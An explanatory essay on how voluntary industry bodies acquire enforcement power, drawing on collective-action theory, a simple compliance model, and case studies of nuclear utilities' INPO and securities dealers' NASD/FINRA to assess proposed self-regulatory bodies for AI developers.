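# How voluntary industry bodies for AI evaluation and incident sharing gain enforcement power

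## How a body that nobody has to join can enforce rules

A voluntary industry body is an organisation that firms may join or leave without breaking any law, such as a trade association, a certification scheme or a club of companies that exchange security warnings. Many of these bodies only advise, but a few inspect their members, or fine and expel those that break the rules, and the members accept this. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear utilities founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, inspects its members' plants and relies on pressure from other utilities, insurers and the regulator rather than on fines. Companies that develop AI have set up their own bodies since 2023, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers. Some people now want such bodies to test AI models, collect reports of dangerous events and penalise developers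 that break agreed safety rules.

A member of a voluntary body can leave if it dislikes a penalty. A government can fine a firm without the firm's agreement and seize its property if it refuses to pay. A voluntary body can do neither, so its penalties work only on members that would rather accept them than leave. Its enforcement power is the ability to make a member do what it otherwise would not, because refusing would leave the member worse off.

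Some of the penalty for breaking the rules can come from the body itself, through exclusion. Exclusion means refusing, suspending or ending a firm's membership, certification or access to member benefits, which are services the body can deny to outsiders, such as threat information, accreditation or insurance. The rest of the penalty comes from outside backing, which means that a regulator, insurer, customer, platform or court attaches consequences to the body's judgments. Losing a certificate hardly matters unless someone asks for it, but it matters a great deal if no insurer will cover the firm without one.

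Firms can also benefit from a body's work without doing their share. If a safety programme improves the public's opinion of a whole industry, firms that spent nothing on safety, which economists call free riders, gain along with the firms that paid. Free riders can also join the body. If a scheme awards its badge without checking performance, firms with poor records have the most to gain from the badge and the least to fear from joining. This tendency, which economists call adverse selection, can leave a scheme with members that perform worse than the firms that never joined.

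Proposals for AI bodies often conflate information sharing, incident reporting and evaluation, which require very different things of a company. Information sharing is the continuing exchange among firms of threats, vulnerabilities and lessons, and a company that contributes usually gets something back. In incident reporting, a company notifies a designated recipient of a particular harmful or dangerous event under stated criteria, and mostly exposes itself by doing so. Evaluation means testing a model or checking the safety practices around it. If a third-party evaluator (an organisation outside the developer) does this, the developer has to give it access to its systems. A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) might welcome the exchange of warnings but resist the tests. Shared information makes membership worth having, while incident reports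 and evaluations let the body find out who has broken the rules.

### From a useful service to a penalty

A voluntary body usually gains enforcement power in stages. It first provides a service that firms want for their own reasons and come to depend on. It then attaches conditions to membership and, once members have accepted them, starts to penalise breaches, mildly at first, with expulsion in reserve. When insurers, customers or regulators begin to rely on the body's judgments, firms lose much more by leaving. The order can vary, and outside backing sometimes arrives early, but a body that starts with penalties does not yet provide anything it could withdraw from firms that break the rules.

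The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, explained why the service matters so much. People who share an interest do not automatically act on it. A member of a large group benefits from a favourable law whether or not he helped pay for the campaign, and his contribution is too small to decide the outcome, so he keeps his money. He will contribute only if there is what Olson called a selective incentive, a reward or punishment that each person receives depending on whether he contributes. Olson concluded that the big American lobbies of his day were by-products of organisations that had won their members by doing something else, and only then had the strength to pursue the common cause.

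Olson's account of the American Medical Association shows how a voluntary body can discipline members who depend on its services. Doctors valued their medical societies for the journals and for help against malpractice suits, since fellow members would testify for them. In a Michigan survey, 89 per cent of doctors received the association's journal, and fewer than 30 per cent read any medical literature beyond that and the state societies' journals. One doctor who founded a cooperative hospital lost his membership, then found that he had also lost his friendly witnesses and his malpractice insurance. The association also had outside backing from hospitals. According to the economist Reuben Kessel, whom Olson quotes, it pressed hospitals that trained interns to appoint only society members, so a doctor out of favour could end up with no hospital to work in.

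University teachers had no such organisation. Separate learned societies ran their scholarly journals and conferences, and Olson thought the teachers' political association could have rivalled the doctors' association if it had controlled the journals and conferences itself. A body has little power over firms that can easily get its services elsewhere. The doctor's offence seems to have been organising a hospital in a new way, but the same threat would have worked against a dangerous surgeon. However strong a body's enforcement power is, it can serve good rules or merely protect incumbents.

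To enforce rules, a body needs to offer what James Buchanan, another economist, called a club good, which can serve many people at once but can be withheld from those who do not pay. A pure public good, such as clean air, reaches everybody. Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, traces the idea of club goods to Buchanan's belief that people often solve shared problems without government, at least in small groups, where each person adjusts to what the others do. In large groups, Buchanan thought, people take everyone else's behaviour as given and contribute nothing. A feed of warnings about current attacks is a club good. An industry's good name is closer to a public good, since a body cannot withhold it from a firm the public sees as part of the industry. A body whose only product is a better reputation for the industry therefore has very little it can threaten to withhold.

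*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) examines how penalties can work without police to enforce them. It models the merchant courts of medieval Europe, whose judges had little power over a trader who had already left town. In the model, traders never meet the same partner twice. An honest deal earns each side 1. Cheating an honest partner earns more than 1 and leaves the partner with a loss. If traders know nothing about one another's past, everybody cheats.

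The model then adds a judge who keeps records. Before a deal, a trader can pay the judge to learn whether the new partner has any unpaid judgments. If the partner then cheats, a trader who made that enquiry can complain, and the judge awards damages. The cheat can refuse to pay them, and the only consequence is that the judge records the refusal and nobody will deal honestly with him from then on.

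A cheater will therefore pay damages as long as they cost him no more than his future trade is worth. The damages must also wipe out the gain from cheating and cover the victim's cost of complaining, or no victim would bring a complaint to the judge. These requirements can all be met even in unfavorable conditions. In one of the numerical examples, cheating earns seven times as much as an honest deal, looking up a partner costs a third of the profit, a complaint costs three deals' profit, and half of any payment is lost in the transfer. The system still works if traders value the next deal at least 0.9 times as much as the present one.

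Only traders who have consulted the record may use the court. Milgrom and colleagues describe this rule as a bundle, because merchants who buy protection in a dispute for their own benefit also spread the information used to punish cheats. An industry body does much the same when it makes access to threat warnings conditional on filing incident reports.

The story is doubtful as history. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (2012), Edwards and Ogilvie re-examined the fairs that inspired the model and found that public institutions enforced contracts there. *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, the International Center for Law & Economics' review of the 1990 paper, mentions research that doubts whether the merchants' law ever existed as a legal code. The model's mathematics still holds because it never depended on the fairs, but the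 best-known example of private courts managing on their own looks much weaker. Milgrom and colleagues themselves describe fairs that controlled entry and locked up merchants caught cheating, so the penalties went beyond a damaged reputation.

The main source on the size of penalties is Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how people manage shared resources. A summary table, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, lists features that recur in lasting arrangements. These include graduated sanctions, where the penalty depends on the seriousness and context of the offence, and monitoring by people who use the resource or answer at least partly to its users. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) reported experiments in which merely letting participants talk reduced overharvesting, contrary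 to what game theory predicts. She also reported large studies of Nepalese irrigation systems and of forests that challenge the presumption that governments always organise such resources better than users do.

Those findings count against a strict reading of Olson's argument, which, as Ostrom noted, became known as the "zero contribution thesis". They may not carry over to AI companies, since rival developers may expect to put each other out of business, whereas farmers on one canal live beside each other for decades. But graduated penalties are justified in any setting, because a body that can only expel members will not do so over a late report, and its members will learn that small breaches go unpunished.

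Even a modest private judgment can become hard to ignore when outside institutions back it. Underwriters Laboratories, a private American product-testing organisation, became hard for manufacturers to avoid because building codes, insurers and retailers relied on its certificates. The essay *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* draws on this and other histories to argue that self-governance is more credible when it has independent expert assessment, consequences for staying out, participation broad enough to prevent free riding, and a backstop from regulators, insurers or courts. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) favours private standards for AI but concedes that standards are not binding by themselves and that industry can capture the process of writing them. Firms adopt a standard mainly because the market rewards them for doing so.

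The backing goes further in American finance, where industry-funded bodies called self-regulatory organisations (SROs) make and enforce rules for their members under a government agency's supervision.

### What a member weighs

A small model puts these pieces together. It is an illustration, far simpler than the merchant-court model, and its numbers describe no real industry.

Suppose membership is worth V to a firm each period and following the rules costs it c. A firm that breaks the rules saves c, but the body detects the breach with probability q and, if it does, excludes the firm permanently from the next period on. The firm gives the next period a weight d relative to the present one, where d is between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient firm.

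A firm that always complies earns V − c in every period. Adding up all periods with their weights gives (V − c)/(1 − d). A firm that always breaks the rules earns the full V for as long as it escapes detection, and since it survives each period with probability 1 − q, its total is V/(1 − d(1 − q)). Compliance is at least as good as breach when

c ≤ V · dq / (1 − d + dq)

The right-hand side is the cost of the most expensive rule that the body can get a purely self-interested member to follow.

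| Value of membership (V) | Weight on the next period (d) | Chance of detection (q) | Highest cost the member will bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.6 |

For the patient firm that faces a three-in-ten chance of detection, membership yields a net 2.7 in each period if compliance costs 7.3, and all the future periods together are worth about 24 today. A breach saves the firm 7.3 now but carries a 0.3 chance of losing that 24. The expected loss is also 7.3, so the firm does equally well by complying or breaching.

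If the body detects only one breach in twenty, the firm will accept less than half the compliance cost it would have before, even though membership is as valuable and the punishment as severe. A body that supplies an excellent service but cannot observe what its members do can enforce only rules that cost little to follow. Access for evaluators and candid incident reports therefore matter a great deal, but if every report leads to a penalty, members will stop reporting and the detection rate, q, will fall.

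Impatience reduces the bearable cost even more in this example, to 2.3 when d is 0.5. A race can make a firm impatient, because a developer that expects the next year to settle who leads the market, or who survives, will care little about threat bulletins three years from now. The race probably raises c as well, since a test that delays a release by a month costs more when rivals are close behind. More inspection cannot fully make up for impatience. Even if the body detects every breach, the impatient firm will bear a cost of at most 5, which is less than the patient firm accepts with patchy detection. Slow procedure has a similar effect because it delays the loss.

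The remaining option is to raise V, the value of membership. The cost a firm can bear rises in proportion to V, so doubling V to 20 raises the impatient firm's limit from 2.3 to 4.6. A cloud provider, insurer or big customer that insists on membership might double V for a large company, but a better bulletin is unlikely to.

The same reasoning limits fines. A firm whose compliance costs 2, with V at 10, values its future membership at 72 if d is 0.9 and at 8 if d is 0.5. It will leave rather than pay a fine larger than that. According to Milgrom and colleagues, judges at the medieval fairs likewise had to keep an award below what the merchant would gain from attending future fairs.

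V is the difference between what a firm has as a member and what it could arrange alone. A large developer with its own security staff and government contacts can arrange a lot alone, so the biggest firms may have the least to lose from exclusion, however useful the service is to everyone else.

### Whether the body will carry out the threat

The body has so far expelled every offender it caught, but members will not take for granted that it always will. A sanction is credible when members expect the body to apply it because doing so is better for the body than overlooking the breach. Exclusion meets this condition when keeping the offender would harm the other members more than losing it would.

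Keeping an offender makes the badge less believable and teaches other firms that breaches go unpunished. Honest members also resent paying to follow rules that a rival ignores. But expelling the offender means losing its dues, data and expertise, and weakens the body's claim to represent the industry. If the body would lose more by expelling the offender than by keeping it, the members have good reason to find an excuse for leniency, and everyone can predict this.

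Leniency makes the compliance condition harder to meet. Suppose that a body detects three breaches in ten but expels only one in six of the offenders it detects and does not punish the rest. The chance that a breach ends in exclusion is then 0.05. The highest cost that the patient member in the table will bear falls by more than half, from 7.3 to 3.1, even though the body detects as many breaches as before.

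Milgrom and colleagues saw the same problem among merchants, who are reluctant to boycott a trader when trade with him is profitable. In their model, nobody gains by breaking the boycott, because a trader with an unpaid judgment has no future trade to protect and will cheat whoever deals with him. Industry bodies can't rely on this, because an AI developer that has broken a reporting rule may still send accurate warnings about hackers, and its fees are worth as much as any other member's.

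Expelling a member does more damage to a small body. Expelling one of fifty equal members removes 2 per cent of the dues and perhaps a similar share of the shared information, while expelling one of five removes 20 per cent, or more if the offender is larger than the others. Buyers and officials may also stop taking a badge seriously when a leading company does not carry it, and a big firm that has been expelled can found a rival body with looser rules and invite the others to follow. Since the largest members also tend to lose least from exclusion, both conditions are least likely to hold for the firms whose conduct probably matters most.

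Olson argued that small groups organise far more easily than large ones, partly because each member notices whether the others contribute. A handful of frontier developers can found a body quickly and watch one another fairly closely, but they will find it hard to expel one another.

A serious accident at one company can discredit a whole industry, but expelling a careless member helps the others only so far as it removes the danger. A developer that leaves a voluntary body can go on training and selling models, and if something goes wrong, the public may not care that it was no longer a member. The others would then have given up their inspections and their influence over the developer while keeping most of the risk. Expulsion helps them more if a regulator, an insurer or a major customer acts on it, so that the developer has to stop or improve its practices. Outside backing therefore makes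 leaving worse for the offender and can also give the remaining members a reason to go through with the expulsion.

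## Nuclear power: peer inspection backed by insurers and a regulator

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 destroyed one company's reactor and damaged the prospects of every other nuclear utility. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), written by a former head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), counts 237 plants ordered between 1965 and 1978 and 97 cancellations. It lists a severe loss of public trust as part of the background to INPO's founding. Some of the cancellations were unrelated to the accident, but utilities that ran their own plants well now had good reason to worry about badly run plants elsewhere.

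The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside strict federal rules. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded INPO. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described in detail how it worked around 2010.

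The main study of INPO's early years is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Officials told Rees that the industry had been a set of islands or independent baronies before the accident. In his account, the utilities then united against the threat posed by the unsafe utilities among them. Rees calls the result communitarian regulation, in which members hold one another to shared standards of conduct, and he considers it surprisingly successful.

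### What the utilities get for their money

INPO shares each plant's experience with all the others. It analyses events and inspection findings, removes the name of the site and posts the lessons on a private portal. It also writes up good practice for the whole industry and evaluates and accredits each utility's training programmes every two years.

INPO's largest service is the plant evaluation. According to the National Commission, INPO visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every 24 months with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant and another week or two reviewing its findings. It watched crews handle simulated emergencies and looked at how managers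 corrected mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to treat safety as ticking boxes.

Consultants could do some of INPO's work, but they could not easily offer a utility the operating records and experienced staff of every other nuclear utility. Employees whom a utility lent to INPO also returned knowing how other plants solved the same problems. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or a little under $1 million for each of the 104 US reactors, and utilities paid according to how many reactors they owned. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could recruit inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

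### Grades, premiums and other people's accidents

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reads out every site's grade. A chief executive whose site got a 4 has to explain the grade to the others. At the dinner afterwards, INPO names only the plants that earned a 1. At the time of the National Commission's report, about 40 per cent of sites earned a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. The executives may offer to lend staff to a struggling plant. They also sit on the board that INPO's president answers to.

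Embarrassing an executive with a poor grade takes little effort, but the executive can learn to live with it. Sites with the best grades also pay lower premiums to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL covers damage to the plant itself, decontamination and interruptions in power. Its staff can read the grades at INPO's office but don't receive copies.

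NEIL also requires the utilities it insures to be active members of INPO. A utility that leaves INPO must tell NEIL promptly and show how it will arrange equivalent oversight. No utility had left when the National Commission reported, and the commission expected NEIL's board to discuss soon whether to withdraw cover from any that tried. Membership is voluntary in law, but a utility that gives it up may have to run a very expensive plant without insurance. A threat to withdraw cover is more credible than a threat to expel a utility from INPO, because the other policyholders pay for a careless member's losses and save money by dropping it.

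A separate federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, limits an operator's liability for a nuclear accident and makes utilities pay for accidents at plants they do not own. Reddy explains in an essay on insurance and safety that operators must first buy as much private insurance as they can get. If a major accident costs more than this insurance covers, every licensed operator owes a retrospective premium, a payment due only after the accident.

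If, as a simplification, operators split the bill for an accident equally by reactor, a typical utility would pay about 4 per cent of the bill for an accident anywhere in the country, since the 26 utilities of 2010 owned an average of four reactors each. That gives it a reason to care about other utilities' plants, but probably not a strong enough one to send its own inspectors to all of them. INPO spreads the cost of inspection across the utilities, as the law does with the cost of accidents.

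The utility that caused the accident would pay only about 4 per cent of the shared bill. Insurance weakens a firm's reasons to be careful, an effect known as moral hazard. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. In nuclear power, those efforts depend on inspections, and INPO does much of the inspecting. Reddy claims that INPO arose partly because operators feared paying for one another's negligence. He gives no source, and the public reaction to Three Mile Island may have been reason enough.

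Besides the insurers, INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year to discuss trends and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants.

### Peach Bottom

INPO warned Philadelphia Electric about Peach Bottom, its two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, for more than two years before the NRC closed it. The fullest record of those warnings is a letter of 11 January 1988 from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to the chairman of a special committee of the utility's board. The utility's president forwarded the letter to the NRC with a covering note (Austin, 1988).

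INPO's inspectors found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told Philadelphia Electric's chief executive so in person. They returned earlier than usual, in December 1985. Pate wrote that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low", and INPO put it in category 5. In April 1986 he went to Philadelphia to complain privately about an incident in which operators had mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Lessons from similar events at other plants had been shared, but Philadelphia Electric had not trained its operators on them. The company responded to INPO and the NRC with two improvement programmes, and after an evaluation in October 1986 INPO moved the plant up to category 4.

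Peach Bottom kept running for about fifteen months after the evaluation that earned it a grade of 5, although the National Commission wrote that a 5 triggers a shutdown. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. By then, according to Stello (1988) in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, the agency had validated information in the first phase of an investigation. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) blamed inattentive control room operators, and managers at the plant and at headquarters who had failed to identify and correct the problem.

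The National Commission says INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown order, but Pate's own letter attributes it to reports that operators were sleeping on shift. Those reports came from General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired in late 1986 to make the operators more professional. The engineers first told the utility's managers, without result, and then went to the NRC. INPO's inspectors had recognised the low standards and slack supervision behind the misconduct, but Pate's chronology of their visits mentions no sleeping operators before the shutdown, which may be because crews could stay awake for a two-week inspection.

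Pate thought the engineers' presence had probably made the operators behave worse. He warned the board against adding more monitors outside the normal chain of command, because line managers would then feel less responsible. He may have been right about the managers, but outsiders who worked beside the operators had just exposed what the periodic inspections had missed.

The shutdown did not quickly change the executives' minds. At the chief executive's request, INPO set up a five-member industry panel to advise on the recovery, but in August the company sent its plan to the NRC without properly consulting the panel. Pate told the board's committee that the company might well get permission to restart under the plan, but that the plan would not change its approach to running its plants. In September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, reprimanded the executives. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation*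 (1987) reports that a spokesman called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had heard from Zech. INPO put the plant back in category 5. When its team presented further findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

In December the company refused to let INPO see the material from its internal investigation of the sleeping. Pate telephoned the chief operating officer and insisted, and an INPO manager was soon reading about seven inches of paper at the company's headquarters. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. The misconduct was more widespread or serious than the company had told INPO.

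In his January letter, Pate blamed headquarters. He wrote that operators and plant managers had lost their posts, while nobody in the corporate organisation appeared to have been held accountable. He called for major changes in the corporate culture and said that bringing in one senior outsider would not achieve them. He also asked the chief executive to show the letter and its attachments to NEIL, the plant's other utility owners and the NRC's senior managers. He supplied copies for every board member. NEIL was already entitled to some of this material because in 1984 it had asked Philadelphia Electric, as a condition of insurance, to have INPO send it every evaluation report on the company's reactors.

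Austin sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January, commenting that it raised no new substantive issues. Four days later the company announced his early retirement. In *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Status Report*, which covers those weeks, NRC section chief Linville (1988) describes the change as a response to INPO's letter. In March Paquette (1988) told the NRC that he was the new president and would soon also become chairman and chief executive. James Everett, who held those posts, retired in April but stayed on the board as chairman of its executive committee. The National Commission's statement that several top executives lost their jobs sounds harsher than these documents.

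The NRC's fine had little to do with the changes at the top, since it came months later, in August 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) described the $1.25 million penalty as the largest in the agency's history. The plant's other owners were liable for part of it, and the whole fine equalled about 0.04 per cent of Philadelphia Electric's 1987 electricity revenue of $2.8 billion.

INPO's private grades and warnings had led to improvement programmes, but the executives still resisted the conclusion that they were the problem. The shutdown cost the company much more because it left two reactors idle, yet the president and the chief executive were still in office nine months later. Austin left three weeks after INPO wrote to the directors, who could replace him. The letter probably had such an effect because the plant was already closed and the company needed the NRC's permission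 to reopen it.

INPO did this by telling more and more people what it knew about Philadelphia Electric, first the chief executive, then the board, the insurer, the co-owners and the regulator. It did not threaten to expel the company. The widening disclosure worked as a graduated sanction of the kind Ostrom described. Each step was possible only because INPO had kept its findings confidential until then.

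### Whether the plants became safer

American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979 on the measures the industry tracks. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell by more than 90 per cent. Among workers with a measurable radiation dose, the average dose also fell by more than 90 per cent between 1983 and 2008. The National Commission concluded that INPO appeared to have helped, and the evidence does not support a much stronger conclusion.

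Nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every nuclear utility belonged to it, leaving no similar plants outside it for comparison. The NRC and the insurers were also inspecting the same plants. Owners had a commercial reason to prevent emergency shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing, and crews presumably improved with experience.

These measures are also a poor guide to the risk of a meltdown, the disaster that INPO exists to prevent. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, but meltdowns are so rare that this is limited evidence of safety. About 100 reactors running for 30 years make 3,000 reactor-years. If the chance of a meltdown were 1 in 3,000 per reactor-year, there would be a 37 per cent chance of having none in that time. Even if it were 1 in 1,000, which would be alarming, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of having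 none.

A near miss in 2002 is hard to reconcile with the encouraging figures. Workers at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to contain the pressure. The corrosion had advanced for years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant.

Stronger penalties would not have helped the inspectors notice the corrosion, but might have made the owner look harder. Inspectors from other nuclear plants know what to look for, but they may also share the industry's assumptions about which problems are routine. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants with too little rigour and scepticism. It has also questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

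### Who gets to see the grades

People who live near a nuclear plant do not learn its INPO grade. The usual argument for this confidentiality is that managers will speak openly to inspectors only if their answers cannot end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. This is plausible for ordinary mistakes, since a plant loses little by describing a faulty valve to other plants that may have the same one. But managers whose own jobs are at risk have reasons to hide the truth even from a private inspector. Despite the confidentiality, Philadelphia Electric's executives told outsiders that things were going well and tried to keep the investigation material from INPO itself.

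Secrecy probably did limited harm at Peach Bottom, because the NRC had its own inspectors. In June 1986, well before the shutdown, it sent the company an assessment that criticised the plant's management in much the same terms as INPO had. Without such a regulator, nobody outside the industry would have known that the plant was in trouble unless INPO or the company told them.

Private inspection can also displace public scrutiny. When petitioners asked for hearings on what had gone wrong at Peach Bottom, the NRC replied that it saw no need for formal hearings because INPO's report and the NRC's own inspection reports already covered the problems. INPO had written its letter for a company's directors and marked it private and confidential. The petitioners could not question its author as they might have questioned a witness at a hearing.

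INPO could protect the public better and still keep its grades confidential if it had to tell the regulator whenever a plant fell below a set grade. Managers would know in advance which findings could stay private. They would probably argue harder over grades near the threshold, and inspectors might hesitate to give a grade that triggered a report, but fixing the lowest-graded plants would no longer depend on whether their owners accepted criticism.

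### How far other industries can copy it

The National Commission thought oil companies could learn from INPO but doubted that they could copy it in full. Nuclear plants stand on fixed sites, use a small number of known designs and work under detailed federal regulation. Oil companies are more varied, and a senior official warned the commission that they might not want competitors to see their proprietary technology during inspections.

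In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful about AI. They draw four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, and argue that voluntary bodies can use AI developers' expertise and resources to reduce the risks. Five of their recommendations are for industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum and two are for national regulators. The Peach Bottom case supports addressing both, since INPO's private warnings achieved much less before the NRC closed the plant than afterwards.

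AI developers would probably find INPO's inspections harder to accept than the utilities did. Most American utilities in the 1980s had a local monopoly, so they lost few customers if another utility learned how they ran a reactor. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. An AI body that copied INPO's teams would ask each developer to let its rivals' engineers study its systems for two weeks.

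## Securities dealers: from private club to supervised regulator

About 3,200 competing American securities firms fund a private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), that inspects, fines and occasionally expels them. FINRA employs its own examiners, so no firm has to open its books to a rival's staff. According to Kahn (2026) in *A FINRA for AI?*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested in July 2026 that AI should have a body modelled on FINRA. Much of FINRA's power comes from federal law, but its forerunners were clubs that a broker could leave, and they needed another way to make members obey.

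### Access to the trading floor

Stock exchanges were the first of these clubs. In 1792, 24 New York brokers signed the Buttonwood Agreement, promising to give one another preference in their dealings and to charge customers a commission of at least 0.25 per cent. The New York Stock Exchange grew out of this agreement.

An exchange brings buyers and sellers together, and becomes more useful as more of them use it. A broker with access to the floor could find a buyer quickly, while an outsider had to pay a member to find one. A suspended broker therefore lost part of his profit on every trade and probably some of his customers. The threat of suspension was credible because those customers would move to the remaining members. But members also used their control of the floor to keep commissions high, which did not benefit investors.

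Dealers traded many securities from their own offices rather than on an exchange. In this over-the-counter market, nobody could punish a dealer by barring him from the place where he traded. In 1912 investment houses founded the Investment Bankers' Association of America to raise standards in their business. According to the SEC Historical Society, the association had no enforcement power, and many of its members preferred it that way.

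### A discount for members only

The bankers gained legal backing in 1933, when the National Industrial Recovery Act allowed industries to write codes of conduct that the government would recognise. They regulated themselves under their code for about 18 months, until the Supreme Court struck the system down in 1935. Their committee then worked on a replacement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the markets.

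The SEC had its own reasons to want a dealers' association. In a speech on the bill, it described unethical practices that were "probably beyond the reach of statutory law". An association could punish dealers for unfair conduct that no statute prohibited. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, compared the government's role to keeping a shotgun behind the door, loaded and well oiled, and hoping never to use it.

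The Maloney Act (U.S. Congress, 1938) let an association of dealers register with the SEC. A registered association had to accept almost any dealer who applied, apart from those with certain disciplinary records. It had to punish members who broke its rules by expulsion, suspension, fine, censure or another fitting penalty. Before doing so, it had to tell them the specific charges and hear their defence. It could not fix prices or commissions.

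The Act also let a registered association put non-members at a disadvantage. The association could require its members to deal with non-members only at the prices and on the terms they offered the general public, while members still gave one another trade discounts. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which registered in August 1939, adopted such a rule.

The rule hurt because of how dealers sell new securities. A company sells its new shares to underwriters, who sell some to other dealers for less than the public price. Those dealers earn the difference when they resell the shares to their customers.

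Suppose the public pays $100 for a new share and the underwriters charge other members $98. A member who sells 10,000 shares takes in $20,000 more than he paid. If his salesmen and office cost him $12,000, he keeps $8,000. A dealer outside the association with the same expenses must pay the full $100 per share, so he loses $12,000 if he resells at $100. To match the member's profit he would have to charge $102, but his customers can buy the same share from any member for $100, so he will probably stay out of the offering.

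A member who takes part in ten such offerings a year earns $80,000 that he could not earn as a non-member. In the simple model of a member's decision to comply, a patient dealer with a three-in-ten chance of being caught breaking the rules would follow rules that cost him up to about $58,000 a year to keep that income.

A registered association needed the SEC's approval to admit a dealer whom another association or an exchange had expelled for unfair dealing, which made it hard for an expelled dealer to start again elsewhere. The Act's framers had expected several associations, perhaps one for each region, but for decades NASD was the only one open to ordinary dealers, so members who found its rules too strict had no more lenient association to join.

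By the end of 1939, NASD had 2,616 member firms, fewer than half of the dealers registered with the SEC around that time. By 1962 it had about 4,750 of the 5,785 registered firms, or 82 per cent. The firms that remained outside included sales organisations that dealt directly with the public and so had less need for discounts from other dealers.

Dealers who depended on underwriting therefore had to join NASD in practice from its early years, although they could legally stay out. In 1983 Congress amended the securities laws to require nearly all brokers and dealers to join a registered association. NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm in 2007 to form FINRA. A broker that left FINRA today would generally break the law if it kept trading with the public, so membership is no longer voluntary.

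### Examinations, fines and bars

FINRA examined 970 firms under its risk-based programme in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). That is about three firms in ten, although riskier firms can expect more frequent examinations. FINRA also worked on more than 6,500 investigations and examinations opened for a particular cause, and monitored trading across the stock and options exchanges for signs of manipulation.

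If examiners find a serious breach, FINRA's enforcement staff can demand documents and testimony and then bring charges. Representatives of member firms help decide some cases. A firm or broker that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*).

The table's figures for 2025 come from the annual report. Those for earlier years come from FINRA's *Key Statistics* and include some cases that FINRA handled for exchanges.

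| Year | Firms expelled | Firms suspended | People barred | People suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 2 | 246 | 375 |
| 2021 | 1 | 3 | 269 | 386 |
| 2022 | 7 | 3 | 227 | 328 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 178 | 257 |
| 2024 | 4 | 4 | 182 | 354 |
| 2025 | 1 | 4 | 187 | 235 |

FINRA expelled 20 firms in these six years and barred 1,289 people from the industry, or about 64 people for each firm. A bar ends a broker's career in the business, but the employer can keep serving customers and paying fees to FINRA. FINRA therefore loses very little by barring someone, which makes the threat credible. Barring the people who ran an expelled firm also keeps them from opening another one. In June 2026 FINRA expelled a New York firm and barred its founders over claims that they had earned the firm millions by trading excessively in customers' accounts (Perera, 2026, *FINRA Expels NY Firm, Bars Founders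 Over Churning Scheme*).

FINRA fines firms much more often than it expels them. It imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. About a third of this came from one $26 million fine on two Robinhood companies for poor supervision and failures in their controls against money laundering. FINRA took 431 disciplinary actions that year, 22 per cent fewer than in 2024, according to a law firm's count cited in Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*.

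FINRA plans its operating budget as if it will collect no fines, and its board may spend any fines it does collect only on certain purposes, such as investor education and better surveillance systems. This weakens its incentive to fine members to cover operating costs. Thomas notes that critics still see a conflict of interest in letting FINRA spend fines at all.

Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thinks its fines are too low. He has said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. A purely voluntary body might have to tolerate this or lose members, but FINRA's members cannot easily leave, so it could raise its fines much further.

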